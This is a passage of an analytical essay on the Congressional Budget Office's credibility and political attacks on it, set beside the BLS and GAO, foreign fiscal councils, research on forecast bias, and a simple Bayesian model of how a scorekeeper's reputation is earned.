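In 2025 the administration and congressional Republicans attacked CBO's score of their tax law, but its funding went up. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asked for $75.8 million for fiscal year 2026, $5.8 million more than the year before. His request for 2027 was $76.3 million, which he described as $1.5 million above current funding. Congress, where Republicans controlled both chambers, must therefore have raised CBO's funding from about $70.0 million to about $74.8 million, giving it more than four fifths of the increase he had asked for.

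Congress can also weaken CBO slowly by freezing its budget, which attracts little attention. In April 2025, Swagel told Senate appropriators that with that year's funding, CBO would keep its staff at about 270 and defer hiring. When CBO has fewer analysts, bills wait longer for a score, and leaders have a better excuse to vote without one.

### Attacks on reputation

CBO's critics made more specific charges in 2025 than Mick Mulvaney had in 2017. In June the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that no CBO employee had donated to a Republican since 2000, while many had donated to Democrats. Speaker Mike Johnson also pointed to the staff's donations. President Trump accused the office of deliberately assuming low economic growth.

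Donations are some evidence of how analysts vote, and a staff that leaned heavily one way might share blind spots that reviewers would miss. But this is a weak objection to this score, because most of the law's cost was lost revenue, and the Joint Committee on Taxation's staff, not CBO's, made most of those estimates. The growth forecast Trump objected to, about 1.8 percent a year, was also the Federal Reserve's long-run figure at the time.

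CBO's critics kept using its numbers. In August 2025 CBO estimated that higher tariffs would reduce deficits by about $4 trillion over ten years, and administration officials quoted the figure approvingly. The House Budget Committee under Jodey Arrington later relied on CBO's projections to attack the Democrats' drug law and to praise the Republicans' tax law. They would have little reason to cite CBO if they thought the public had stopped believing it.

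Democrats have also disputed CBO's estimates. During the debate over the Affordable Care Act, as the Concord Coalition notes, they complained that CBO underestimated how well their proposals would control costs. In November 2021 CBO estimated that extra tax enforcement in President Biden's Build Back Better bill would raise $207 billion, about half of the Treasury's estimate. The White House urged members of Congress to rely on the Treasury's estimate.

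Open hostility toward CBO often coexists with private respect for it. Roll Call's *Respected CBO staffer retires after nearly a half century* (2024) reports that the Senate Budget Committee's Democratic chairman and its senior Republican, Charles Grassley, both praised Robert Sunshine, a senior CBO official, when he retired in September 2024. Grassley said that both parties regarded Sunshine highly. On the day Sunshine left, members of the two parties were arguing over CBO's work.

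CBO mostly answers critics with explanations. At a House Budget Committee hearing on November 18, 2025, less than two weeks after reports of a cyber intrusion at the agency, Swagel described how CBO had supported Congress during reconciliation. Eight members, all Republicans, then sent written questions, and CBO published its replies as *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing*. Such explanations probably do little to persuade a hostile member, but they give other members something to check and let CBO respond without accusing anyone of bad faith, which would look partisan.

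### Voting without the number

A majority that expects an unfavorable score can vote before CBO publishes it. On May 4, 2017, the House passed its health bill by 217 votes to 213. CBO had scored earlier versions, but Republicans had since added an amendment letting states waive some insurance rules. CBO published its estimate of the amended bill on May 24.

House members voted on the bill in May without knowing its effect on coverage, but their leaders still needed CBO's estimate of its effect on the deficit. The leaders held the bill back from the Senate until CBO confirmed that it saved enough money to qualify for reconciliation, because otherwise the House might have had to vote again.

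The House passed its version of the tax bill by a single vote on May 22, 2025. CBO had estimated much of the legislation while committees were working on it, but didn't publish its estimate of the bill as passed until June 4. This was a milder case, since members already knew the bill would cost trillions of dollars.

Wavering members can refuse to vote until CBO has scored a bill, as a few moderate House Democrats did with Build Back Better in November 2021. CBO completed its estimates on November 18, and the House passed the bill the next morning. In September 2017 Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, announced her opposition to her party's last attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act shortly after CBO released a partial analysis. She cited the analysis but also had other objections, so it may not have decided her position. A score seems to matter most when a few undecided members can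 determine the outcome and want a reason they can give in public.

Delay is also a problem for bills nobody is trying to rush. Each quarter CBO reports what it has published and what it is still working on. CBO (2026), the report for the end of 2025, also covers estimates for the House's Suspension Calendar, which can bring bills with broad support to a vote very quickly. Those bills compete for analysts' time with committee bills that have waited longer. A backlog hurts CBO's standing even if every finished estimate is sound. The sponsor of an unscored bill has no estimate to defend it with, and a chairman who wants to skip the score can blame CBO for the delay.

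Majorities can also accept CBO's score but change the baseline or budget rules it is measured against. The 2025 change of baseline is the largest example. In January 2021, House Democrats adopted rules that let their Budget Committee chairman exempt pandemic and climate measures from the pay-as-you-go requirement. Neither change required discrediting CBO or winning any minority votes. Procedure is therefore the office's weakest point, because a majority can use it to get around an unwelcome score while still praising the people who produced it.

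### The complaint from the left

Some progressives think that scores have too much influence even when they are honest. The American Prospect's essay calls CBO a relatively honest broker but objects that Washington has come to judge bills by their cost. Neither CBO nor any office of similar standing estimates the value of a bill's goals. Scott Lilly, a longtime Democratic House aide, gave the extreme example of the Second World War, which left the United States with a debt larger than its economy. Few people think the country should have stayed out of the war to avoid the borrowing.

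The essay also objects to particular assumptions. CBO assumed that only 6 percent of new highway money would be spent in the first year, so it would count an extra $10 billion to create jobs in a recession as $600 million of immediate spending. It did not count the benefits of lower carbon emissions when it scored environmental bills. Stephanie Kelton, an economist who advised Senator Bernie Sanders, described CBO's models as Keynesian in the short run and classical in the long run, because in them public spending raises output at first, then raises interest rates and displaces private investment. She thought this understated the long-term benefits of Sanders's infrastructure plan.

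Conservatives who believe tax cuts pay for themselves make nearly the same complaint. Each side thinks CBO leaves out the main economic benefit of its program, and CBO gives both the same answer, based on mainstream economics. If mainstream economics is wrong, CBO is wrong too, and comparing its errors on Democratic and Republican laws might never reveal the problem.

The essay criticizes CBO, for example, for forecasting interest rates that were too high throughout the 2010s. It reports that CBO had cut its long-term forecast from 3.7 to 2.9 percent, which removed $2.2 trillion of projected interest costs. The criticism was fair at the time. But rates rose sharply from 2022, and ten-year Treasury bonds have mostly yielded around 4 percent or more since 2023, so CBO's old forecast turned out to be closer than the lower one its critics welcomed. Inflation explains much of the rise, so the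 rise doesn't settle whether deficits push rates up.

The essay's best argument is that a score can change after Congress has relied on it. Congress wrote the 2017 tax law under a $1.5 trillion limit, and the initial estimate was $1.438 trillion. By April 2018 the estimate was $1.889 trillion, an increase the essay attributes mostly to changed assumptions about corporate taxes. No procedure reopens a law when its score rises above the limit. Treating one point estimate as decisive on the day of a vote gives it more weight than its accuracy warrants. But dropping binding scores would not necessarily favor progressive programs, since without the limit Republicans could have passed a larger tax cut in 2017.

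### Two neighboring offices

CBO's legal protections look weak, but presidents have no direct control over its director. Two recent cases show how much that matters.

| Office | Who chooses its head | Term | Who can remove its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | Leaders of the House and Senate | Four years, renewable | Either chamber, by resolution |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | President, with Senate approval | Four years | President |
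| Government Accountability Office | President, with Senate approval, after a congressional commission recommends candidates | Fifteen years, not renewable | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution on specified grounds |

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official employment figures, reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July and lowered its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the numbers. The Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

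Trump's supporters had a legitimate concern about accuracy. Fewer employers were answering the bureau's surveys, and in September 2025 BLS announced that it had probably overstated job growth in the year to March 2025 by 911,000. But revisions are how the bureau corrects early figures when late responses arrive, and the commissioner doesn't compile the data. Large errors were a reason to spend more on the surveys, but they weren't evidence that anyone had manipulated the figures.

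Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, a Heritage Foundation economist who had often criticized the bureau, and withdrew the nomination at the end of September after Republican senators expressed doubts. The career staff continued to produce the figures. The lasting harm is probably to the credibility of favorable reports, because the dismissal gives people who distrust Trump a reason to doubt strong jobs numbers they would previously have accepted, even if the staff work as before.

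The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), as Congress renamed its auditor in 2004, has the most job security of the three, which makes each appointment more important. On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House budget office, to a fifteen-year term as comptroller general. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections and would control Congress for less than two more months.

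GAO had repeatedly found that Ueland's office broke the impoundment law by withholding money. Rosenberg (2026) explains in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* that the post of comptroller general matters because its holder can sue the administration over withheld funds, and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that nobody else may have standing to do so.

Selecting a comptroller general usually takes time. A ten-member congressional commission considers candidates and sends the president at least three names. Gene Dodaro became comptroller general in 2010 after a yearlong search with 13 interviews, and the Senate confirmed him by unanimous consent. This time, Heckman (2026) reports in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, members had 24 hours to find candidates. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on appropriations, reports that the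 commission held no formal meetings.

Ueland's defenders pointed to his experience, which included more than two decades in the Senate and the executive branch and a period as staff director for the Senate Budget Committee's Republicans. Senator James Lankford described him as fair and straightforward, and even John Curtis, a Republican who thought the choice too partisan, called him very qualified, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for comptroller general?*, relaying Politico's reporting. Lankford also thought the White House had followed the letter of the law, though he was less sure about its spirit. At his hearing, Ueland said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody", as WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reported, and he promised to consult GAO's legal advisers about recusing himself.

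The administration also argued that GAO was already partisan. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) quotes Russell Vought, Ueland's superior, as saying that the office's legal judgments depend on whether Democrats hold the White House. In support, he could cite GAO's findings that Trump's first administration had illegally withheld aid to Ukraine (2020) and that Biden's delays in spending border wall money were lawful (2021). The facts differed, so these two cases don't establish bias. But if Vought's charge were true, the remedy would be a head whom both parties trusted, and a one-party process made that harder to achieve.

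Ueland said that he had deliberately not read GAO's findings against his office, to avoid prejudging them. In written replies he described himself as "not conversant" with the legal questions about withheld funds, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). Refusing to prejudge would be normal for a judge, but it was less convincing from an official who helped run the office under investigation.

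The best objection came from 540 former GAO employees, in an open letter quoted in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. They argued that if one party regards the leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". The career analysts could lose the credibility that makes their work useful, even if they remained rigorous.

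The Senate Homeland Security Committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on December 1, with every Democrat opposed. In early December the full Senate had not yet voted on him. Thom Tillis, a Republican, had blocked an attempt to confirm him in a group with other nominees. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* noted that Curtis and Collins also seemed doubtful, and that Republicans would lose a seat in mid-December, when a newly elected Democrat from Ohio took office. If the Senate confirms Ueland, Democrats probably could not remove him before 2029, because removal by joint resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

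### Whether people discount the other side's numbers

The former GAO employees were making a prediction about readers that researchers have rarely tested. Researchers have run few surveys or experiments on whether people give less weight to a CBO score when it hurts their own party. Polls on trust in government agencies don't measure this, because someone may say they trust CBO and still dismiss its estimate of a bill they support.

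An experiment could measure how much partisans discount CBO's estimates. Suppose Republicans and Democrats both guess that a Republican tax bill would cost $200 billion, and researchers then tell them that CBO estimates $600 billion. If Democrats raise their guess to $500 billion and Republicans raise theirs to $300 billion, Democrats have moved three quarters of the way to CBO's number and Republicans one quarter. Repeating the test with a Democratic spending bill would show whether each party discounts unwelcome numbers or whether Republicans trust CBO less. Attributing the same figure to the White House or a party's research group would show how much CBO's name affects the revisions.

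The closest experiments tested corrections of political claims, though none involved a scorekeeper with a reputation of its own. In 2006 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had students read a mock news story in which President Bush claimed that his tax cuts had raised revenue. Some versions added that revenue had fallen. Among conservatives who read this correction, 67 percent agreed with Bush's claim, compared with 36 percent of those who did not read it. The result became famous, but it was probably unusual. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested 52 claims on more than 10,000 people and found no correction that made beliefs less accurate. People generally moved toward the evidence, though often not far.

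Votes are the main evidence of how much legislators trust CBO. At least 115 House Republicans voted to protect CBO's analysts in 2017, and moderates in 2021 wouldn't vote without a score. But most members of each party voted for their side's bill after an unfavorable estimate. Members can believe a score and still think the bill is worth the money, so their votes don't show how much they discounted the score.

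### Choosing the next director

Swagel announced in November 2026 that he would retire in January, when his term ends. Democrats will then control both chambers. Steptoe reports that the incoming budget chairs, Senator Tim Kaine and Representative Brendan Boyle, will vet the candidates and recommend one to congressional leaders.

A divided Congress appointed Swagel both times. When leaders reappointed him in July 2023, Sheldon Whitehouse, then the Democratic chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, called him "a fair arbiter when scoring bills" (House Budget Committee, 2023). Boyle called him a "trusted steward" of the office in a statement published by the House Budget Committee Democrats.

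Kaine and Boyle won't need any Republican votes to choose a director. This is common, since only two of CBO's ten directors, Rudolph Penner and Swagel, first took office under a divided Congress. Single-party majorities chose Elmendorf and Hall, and both produced estimates that hurt the party that picked them. A one-party choice can work, but the other party can easily blame bias for the first score it dislikes.

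Democrats have spent weeks arguing that a rushed selection without the other party would damage GAO. *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised a bipartisan process for choosing a comptroller general. The law on CBO's director requires no commission or list of candidates, so consulting Republicans would be up to Kaine and Boyle. Getting an endorsement from the committees' senior Republicans would somewhat limit Democrats' choice, but it would also make the new director's scores of Republican bills harder to dismiss as partisan.

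The chairs do not need to choose a director immediately. The law lets a director stay on until a successor arrives, as Hall did for five months. If Swagel instead leaves on schedule, the deputy director will run the office until Congress chooses someone.

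## Copying the model: fiscal councils in other countries

Much of CBO's protection comes from custom, so a country that copied its statute would get an office that a hostile majority could easily weaken. Founders of fiscal councils in other countries have had to decide which parts of the model to copy and which protections to write into law.

*Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, counted 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. The count included only permanent agencies with a mandate to assess fiscal policy publicly and without partisan influence. European countries founded many of the new councils, partly because European Union rules require independent oversight of national budgets.

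### What a founder has to decide

Few of these councils do the same job as CBO. The IMF's figures show how many have each task in their mandate:

| Task | Share of the 54 councils |
|---|---|
| Assess the government's forecasts | 81 percent |
| Monitor fiscal rules, which are lasting numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending | 78 percent |
| Recommend policies | 74 percent |
| Analyze whether public finances are sustainable in the long run | 63 percent |
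| Estimate the cost of individual measures | 39 percent |
| Prepare forecasts | 31 percent |

A country setting up a fiscal council first has to decide whether the council will produce the official forecast or only assess the government's. Suppose the finance ministry expects the economy to grow by 3 percent and the deficit to be 2.5 percent of GDP. The council expects growth of only 2 percent. By a common rule of thumb for European countries, a point less growth adds about half a point of GDP to the deficit, so the council would expect a deficit of 3 percent. If the council writes the official forecast, the government has to plan for 3 percent. If it only assesses the ministry's forecast, it can call 2.5 percent optimistic, but the ministry can keep that figure. Only a handful of countries require the government to use the council's forecast. In a few others, the government must either use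 it or explain publicly why it has not.

A council that writes the forecast has more influence, but it also takes the blame for every error and can't criticize the forecast from outside. The economist George Kopits, who chaired Hungary's first fiscal council, says in *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2011) that such bodies' forecasts are not necessarily more accurate than other official or private ones, and that their advantage is that they publish all of their data and methods.

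The second decision is whether to cost individual bills. About 21 councils have that task, and only about a tenth of all councils include cost estimates in their published reports. One reason is that costing requires many staff. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), the manual for the IMF's data, lists councils with as few as three people and others with more than 200. An office of three can judge whether a growth forecast is plausible, but it could not score hundreds of bills a year. Most fiscal councils are therefore not scorekeepers in the way CBO is.

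Three quarters of councils are allowed to recommend policies, which CBO has avoided since its founding. The *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions*, published in 2014 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), favors CBO's approach of staying out of normative policy-making, to avoid even the appearance of partisanship. Kopits also thinks that councils in Sweden and Belgium risk their neutrality by giving advice or recommending targets. But the risk depends on the council's other work. A council that only checks whether the budget meets a debt limit risks little by saying that the government should borrow less, because nobody relies on it to score the opposition's bills.

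A country that creates a fiscal council also has to choose whom it serves. Canada, Italy and the United States have parliamentary budget offices, France and Finland use their audit offices, and Belgium and Croatia have separate bodies attached to the executive. Kopits argues that the choice depends on the system of government. Where voters elect a president separately, independence from the executive is usually enough. In a parliamentary system, the government normally controls the majority in parliament, so he would make the council independent of both.

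The OECD accepts either arrangement provided that the council sends its reports to parliament in time for debate and its leaders can testify. It applied its principles to a bill for a fiscal council in Northern Ireland and found that the bill made no provision for the council to work with the legislature, the media or the public (OECD, 2025). This would have made the council less useful to the people meant to hold the government to account.

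Under the OECD principles, a council should have funding that matches its tasks, preferably committed several years ahead, and a legal right to all relevant information. Ireland charges its council's funding to the Central Fund, outside the annual budget process. Italy sets its office's funding in legislation. South Korea's budget office has its own line in the National Assembly's budget, but it needs the Speaker's permission to ask government agencies for data. The OECD also wants laws to state the grounds for dismissing a council's head, which CBO's law does not do.

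### The Netherlands: costing promises before the election

The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) dates from 1945. Since 1986 it has also analyzed parties' election manifestos at their request. In the months before an election, participating parties send the CPB detailed proposals in confidence. Its staff estimate the effects on the budget, employment and household incomes, using the same baseline for every party. The parties can revise their proposals after seeing the first results, and the CPB publishes all the analyses together shortly before the vote.

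In the United States, a governing party can usually get official estimates of its plans much more easily than a challenger can during a campaign. The CPB gives both the same service. Because no Dutch party governs alone, the parties must negotiate a coalition agreement after the election, which is easier if they have already accepted one set of figures for their plans.

Dutch parties plan around the CPB's models, much as congressional committees write bills to get a good CBO score. If a model predicts that lower unemployment benefits will raise employment in the long run, a party can improve its published results by cutting benefits slightly, whether or not it cares about the policy. Parties can also decline to take part. The Party for Freedom did not submit its manifesto in 2023 and still won the most seats.

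The Dutch CPB has little formal independence, because it is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and the minister appoints its director. Its reputation comes from decades of political parties choosing to send it their plans, a practice that another country would find hard to copy by passing a law.

### Britain: a forecast the Chancellor could skip

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) writes Britain's official economic and fiscal forecasts. Officials in the tax and welfare departments produce most of the first estimates of what the government's tax and spending measures will cost, and the OBR examines them and decides whether to endorse them. It may not examine alternative policies, so it cannot cost opposition parties' plans.

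On September 23, 2022, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of yearly tax cuts without a forecast from the OBR, which had offered to prepare one. The law required two forecasts a year but let the Chancellor choose their dates, so he could announce the plan without one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs rose sharply, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to stop a crisis among pension funds. Prime Minister Liz Truss dismissed Kwarteng three weeks after the announcement, and his successor reversed most of the cuts.

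Nobody can say how much of the market reaction came from the missing forecast. Investors also objected to the borrowing itself, and pension funds' forced sales of bonds made the fall in prices worse. But the episode gave the OBR's supporters an example of what might happen when a government bypasses it, and a new Labour government used it to change the law. Under the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, the Treasury must ask the OBR for an assessment before announcing permanent measures worth at least 1 percent of GDP in a year. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must produce its own report. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have exceeded the threshold.

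The OBR caused its next crisis itself on November 26, 2025, when it accidentally published its outlook online just under an hour before Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, presented her budget. The document revealed £26 billion of tax increases, and Arab News' *UK budget watchdog head quits over early release of Reeves’ budget* (2025) reports that some lawmakers responded with mockery and anger. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, apologized to Parliament the same day. Scotson's *OBR chair resigns over Budget leak* (2025) reports that the investigation called the early release the "worst failure" in the office's fifteen years. The investigation also found that a similar lapse had probably happened earlier that year. Hughes resigned on December 1.

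RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, noted that the resignation followed strained relations between Reeves and the OBR, though she had backed Hughes for a second term that May. Three days before he left, the OBR published a letter showing that its autumn forecasts were better than her public warnings had suggested. Hughes said he resigned because of the early release. Poor IT caused it, and it had nothing to do with the quality of the forecasts, but an office that holds market-sensitive information also needs people to trust its security. In June 2026 the OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) set out interim arrangements for publishing through both the government's website and its own.

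### Hungary: a council without staff, then a veto without much use

Hungary founded its first fiscal council during a crisis. The government's deficit had peaked at nearly 10 percent of GDP in 2006, the highest in the European Union, and investors stopped buying its bonds in October 2008. The next month, as part of a rescue program with the IMF and the European Union, parliament passed a law creating fiscal rules and a Fiscal Council. Eighteen meetings between the parties had produced little agreement, and the main opposition party did not support the law. But parliament elected the council's three members unanimously, which Kopits says was rare in Hungary's polarized politics.

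The founders considered letting the council reject a budget that broke the rules, with parliament able to override the rejection by a two-thirds vote, but they decided against it. Much like CBO, the council got its own technical staff but no enforcement power. It published its first baseline by mid-2009.

Hungary's fiscal council lasted less than two years in its original form. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, and his government withheld some official information from the council and threatened a large cut in its funding. At the end of the year, the government eliminated the council's funding, abolished its staff and narrowed its remit. Kopits has a stake in this account because he lost his post, but the loss of the staff and funding is not in dispute.

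A council of the same name continued with a different design. Hungary's head of state appoints its president for six years, and the other two members are the head of the State Audit Office and the governor of the central bank. In 2011 Kopits left it off his list of genuine fiscal institutions because its members worked part-time, without pay or technical staff. But parliament could not pass a budget unless the council agreed that the budget complied with the constitution's debt rule, a power that the founders had refused the first council.

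Hungary's 2026 budget shows how little the veto restrained the government. The budget set a deficit target of 3.7 percent of GDP and passed even though the Fiscal Council warned of "material risks" to that target, mainly because growth might be lower than planned. The government later raised the target to 4.5 and then 5 percent, and the council criticized its spending before the April 2026 election. Racz (2026) reports in *The new government has effectively started fiscal adjustment* that when Orbán's government left office, its own economy minister expected a deficit of 6.8 percent. The veto applied to whether the planned budget met the debt rule, so it could not stop a government from overspending afterwards.

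Orbán's critics had long warned that a council of his appointees could veto the budget of a party that defeated him. The head of state may dissolve parliament if it does not pass a budget by the end of March, so the veto could also have threatened a new government. In July 2026 parliament, now controlled by Péter Magyar's Tisza party, amended the constitution to remove the veto. A later finance ministry bill would limit the council to giving opinions and give it a separate line in the budget from 2027, according to mfor.hu's *Kiderültek a részletek, így szakítanának Kármán Andrásék az Orbán-kormányok hagyományával*. Removing the veto reduces the council's legal power but makes it more like the usual fiscal council, which relies on persuasion.

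### Canada: a right to data that nobody enforced

Canada's first Parliamentary Budget Officer, Kevin Page, took office in 2008 with a legal right to financial data from government departments but little other protection. His office was part of the Library of Parliament, and the prime minister could dismiss him at will. Early critical reports led to a dispute over his budget. Kopits lists Canada among the countries whose governments responded to criticism by cutting or threatening to cut a council's funding.

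The main fight over data began with the 2012 budget, which promised to cut yearly spending by C$5.2 billion. Page asked departments which jobs and services they would cut, and many refused to tell him. The government argued that his mandate covered money it spent but not money it chose not to spend. That was a weak argument, because nobody can tell whether savings are real without knowing where they come from. Page went to the Federal Court. In April 2013, after his term had ended, the court dismissed the case because it considered his questions hypothetical.

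In 2017 Parliament made the office independent of the library, gave its head a seven-year term and protection from dismissal without cause, and widened the office's access to data. The office also began costing parties' election proposals at their request, as the CPB does. Nicol notes in the lecture slides *Independent Fiscal Councils* that taking on such tasks has helped councils negotiate for more resources.

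### Do councils make forecasts more honest?

Economists have better evidence that governments' own forecasts are optimistic than that councils cure the problem. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries with what happened. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so during booms. de Rugy, in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, charts the average errors for budget balances:

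| Years ahead | Average amount by which the forecast was too optimistic |
|---|---|
| One | 0.2 percent of GDP |
| Two | 0.8 percent of GDP |
| Three | 1.5 percent of GDP |

A government that forecast a balanced budget three years ahead would, on average, have ended up with a deficit of 1.5 percent of GDP. CBO's average error for the coming year is about the same size as the error in the first row, but CBO's forecasts are too pessimistic on average.

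Optimistic errors do not prove that governments deliberately skew their forecasts, because anyone who fails to foresee a recession will look optimistic afterwards, and a few severe recessions can dominate an average. Frankel's later work with Jesse Schreger, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, deals with this by comparing governments with private forecasters, who faced the same surprises. The official forecasts were generally more optimistic. Most euro countries also kept forecasting that their deficits would fall below the European Union's limit of 3 percent of GDP, even when the deficits were above it, while private forecasters did not avoid forecasting deficits over the limit.

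The limit seems to have made the forecasts worse. Suppose a government runs a deficit of 3.4 percent and must show that it will comply next year. It can cut spending, or it can raise its growth forecast by a point, which lowers the projected deficit to 2.9 percent by the earlier rule of thumb. Raising the forecast does the government no harm until the results arrive, possibly after an election.

Since 2000, independent panels of experts in Chile have estimated the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit is temporary. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic, even during booms, and that the country ran surpluses in the expansion of 2002–2007. The panels took over only the inputs that a finance minister would be most tempted to adjust, and did not cost bills or write the budget. Chile is only one country, though, and it might have been cautious without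 the panels.

In a 2013 study of euro countries, Frankel and Schreger found that governments with deficits above the 3 percent limit were less optimistic where an independent institution provided the budget forecasts. The OECD's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026), a set of slides, cites work by Debrun and Kinda that associates well-designed councils with smaller forecast errors and stronger budget balances. These councils are independent in practice, have a role in the budget forecasts, monitor the fiscal rules and are prominent in public debate. The slides also cite work by Beetsma and colleagues that associates councils with greater compliance with fiscal rules.

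The IMF's latest data on the rules themselves are less encouraging. Between 2004 and 2024, countries exceeded their deficit limits 47 percent of the time and their debt limits 44 percent of the time. Some had legal permission, particularly during the pandemic, but many exceeded the limits in ordinary years too.

Alonso and colleagues also scored each country's rules and its council, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the two scores. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method. A country's rules score higher if an independent council monitors them, so the same council can raise both scores. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that strong councils and strong rules support each other.

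### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose ten countries with councils are too optimistic about their budget balances by 0.5 percent of GDP, and ten countries without councils by 1.5 percent. The councils may have reduced the bias by 1 percent of GDP, or governments that wanted honest forecasts may have been the ones that founded councils. Kopits raises this objection himself, writing that a council may be just a formal sign of a political commitment that voters already supported.

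A better method is to compare changes over time. If forecast bias in countries with councils fell from 0.7 percent before the councils existed to 0.5 percent, and bias in countries without them also fell by 0.2 points over the same years, the councils probably achieved nothing. But this method fails when countries set up councils after a crisis, as Hungary did, because forecast errors are usually largest in a crisis and shrink afterwards. A rescue program also forces governments to tighten their budgets at the same time, so the method credits the council with the effects of the recovery and the program.

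The European Union's requirement led governments to create councils that they would not have chosen, but those governments could still decide how strong to make them. A government that wants discipline will probably design a better council, so comparing strong councils with weak ones still doesn't separate the effect of the council from that of the government's own wish for discipline.

A council's record can also understate its influence. A finance minister who knows that the council will criticize an implausible forecast may never write one. The council then has nothing to criticize, and its record looks uneventful even if it has changed every budget. Nobody can observe the budgets the minister would have written without the council.

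The IMF's data are also imperfect because they describe councils' legal arrangements, which may differ from practice. The data list Iran's parliamentary research center as having a legal framework for independence, although the Speaker of parliament leads its board. The entry for Hungary records that a 2011 law expanded the council's tasks but omits the loss of its staff the year before. A study that relied only on these descriptions could count a weakened council as strengthened.

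### Which protections held

Hungary's government could remove the council's staff and money, so it did not need to dismiss the members. Protecting a council's head from dismissal is therefore of limited use without protecting its budget. Ireland's method of funding would force a government to change the law openly, but that would not have stopped Orbán, who had the votes to change the constitution. Venezuela's congressional budget office, modeled largely on CBO, had operated for three years when President Hugo Chávez closed it in 2000.

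The Canadian budget officer's legal right to data failed because Page could not get a court to enforce it. The 2017 law was stronger, but unlike CBO's, it does not let the outgoing officer stay until a successor arrives. When Yves Giroux finished his seven-year term in September 2025 without a permanent successor, the government chose an interim officer for up to six months. An interim head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will make that appointment.

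Britain's 2024 act is better than a duty that only ministers can carry out, because it lets the OBR publish an assessment without permission if a Chancellor ignores it. No Chancellor has yet tested the act with another plan like Kwarteng's, and a parliamentary majority could repeal it.

The remaining protection comes from people outside the government's control. Kopits thought that a council's main defense would be public opinion and financial markets, helped by an alert press. The markets may have helped the OBR in 2022, but they did not save Hungary's council in 2010. The European Union had more success in 2026, when the Hungarian bill to give the council its own budget line was part of the government's effort to meet commitments attached to European recovery funds. Dropping those commitments could have cost Hungary money.

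## When a good reputation is evidence of honesty

A fiscal council that relies on public opinion to defend it needs a good reputation, but the public can be wrong about who deserves one. A partisan office that published honest numbers for ten years would earn the same trust as a neutral office. Because of that trust, its first dishonest number would do more harm than one from a known partisan.

Economists study this problem with simple mathematical models of an adviser and a user. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a user who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown. The adviser is either a friend, who shares the user's interests and tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to the user's. The user can judge which it is only from the adviser's conduct. Advisers therefore become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information,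 and in some situations they benefit from exploiting that credibility. Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987) puts the argument in political terms: an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend because doing so improves its later opportunities.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a legislator is 80 percent sure that a new scorekeeper is honest. An honest scorekeeper always reports accurately, and she thinks a hostile one would do so half the time. Out of 1,000 such scorekeepers, she would expect 800 to be honest and 200 to be hostile. After three reports, all 800 honest ones would still have a clean record, but only 25 of the hostile ones would. She should now be 800/825, or 97 percent, sure that a scorekeeper with a clean record is honest.

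If hostile scorekeepers would always tell the truth at this stage, all 200 of them also have clean records, and she should still be 80 percent sure that the scorekeeper is honest.

| How often a hostile scorekeeper would tell the truth | Trust after three accurate reports | Trust after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 97 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| Nine times in ten | 85 percent | 92 percent |
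| Always, for now | 80 percent | 80 percent |

The legislator sees the same clean record in all three cases. That record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a hostile scorekeeper would have lied on those occasions, and she has to infer this from the scorekeeper's incentives. Most of CBO's cost estimates concern bills that no scorekeeper would risk its reputation to help, so their accuracy is good evidence of the analysts' skill but very little evidence of their motives.

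The CBO's 1994 estimate of Clinton's health plan is better evidence, because a scorekeeper that favored Democrats would have had an unusually strong reason to shade it. If an honest office had a 70 percent chance of publishing a score that hurt the plan and an office with a Democratic lean had a 20 percent chance, a legislator who was 80 percent confident that the office was honest would become 93 percent confident after this one report. The two probabilities are guesses, but the second should be lower because even a partisan office willing to wait would have had little reason to save its credibility for something bigger.

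### When betrayal pays

A hostile adviser has to compare what a lie would bring now with what it would cost later. In simplified form, lying pays when:

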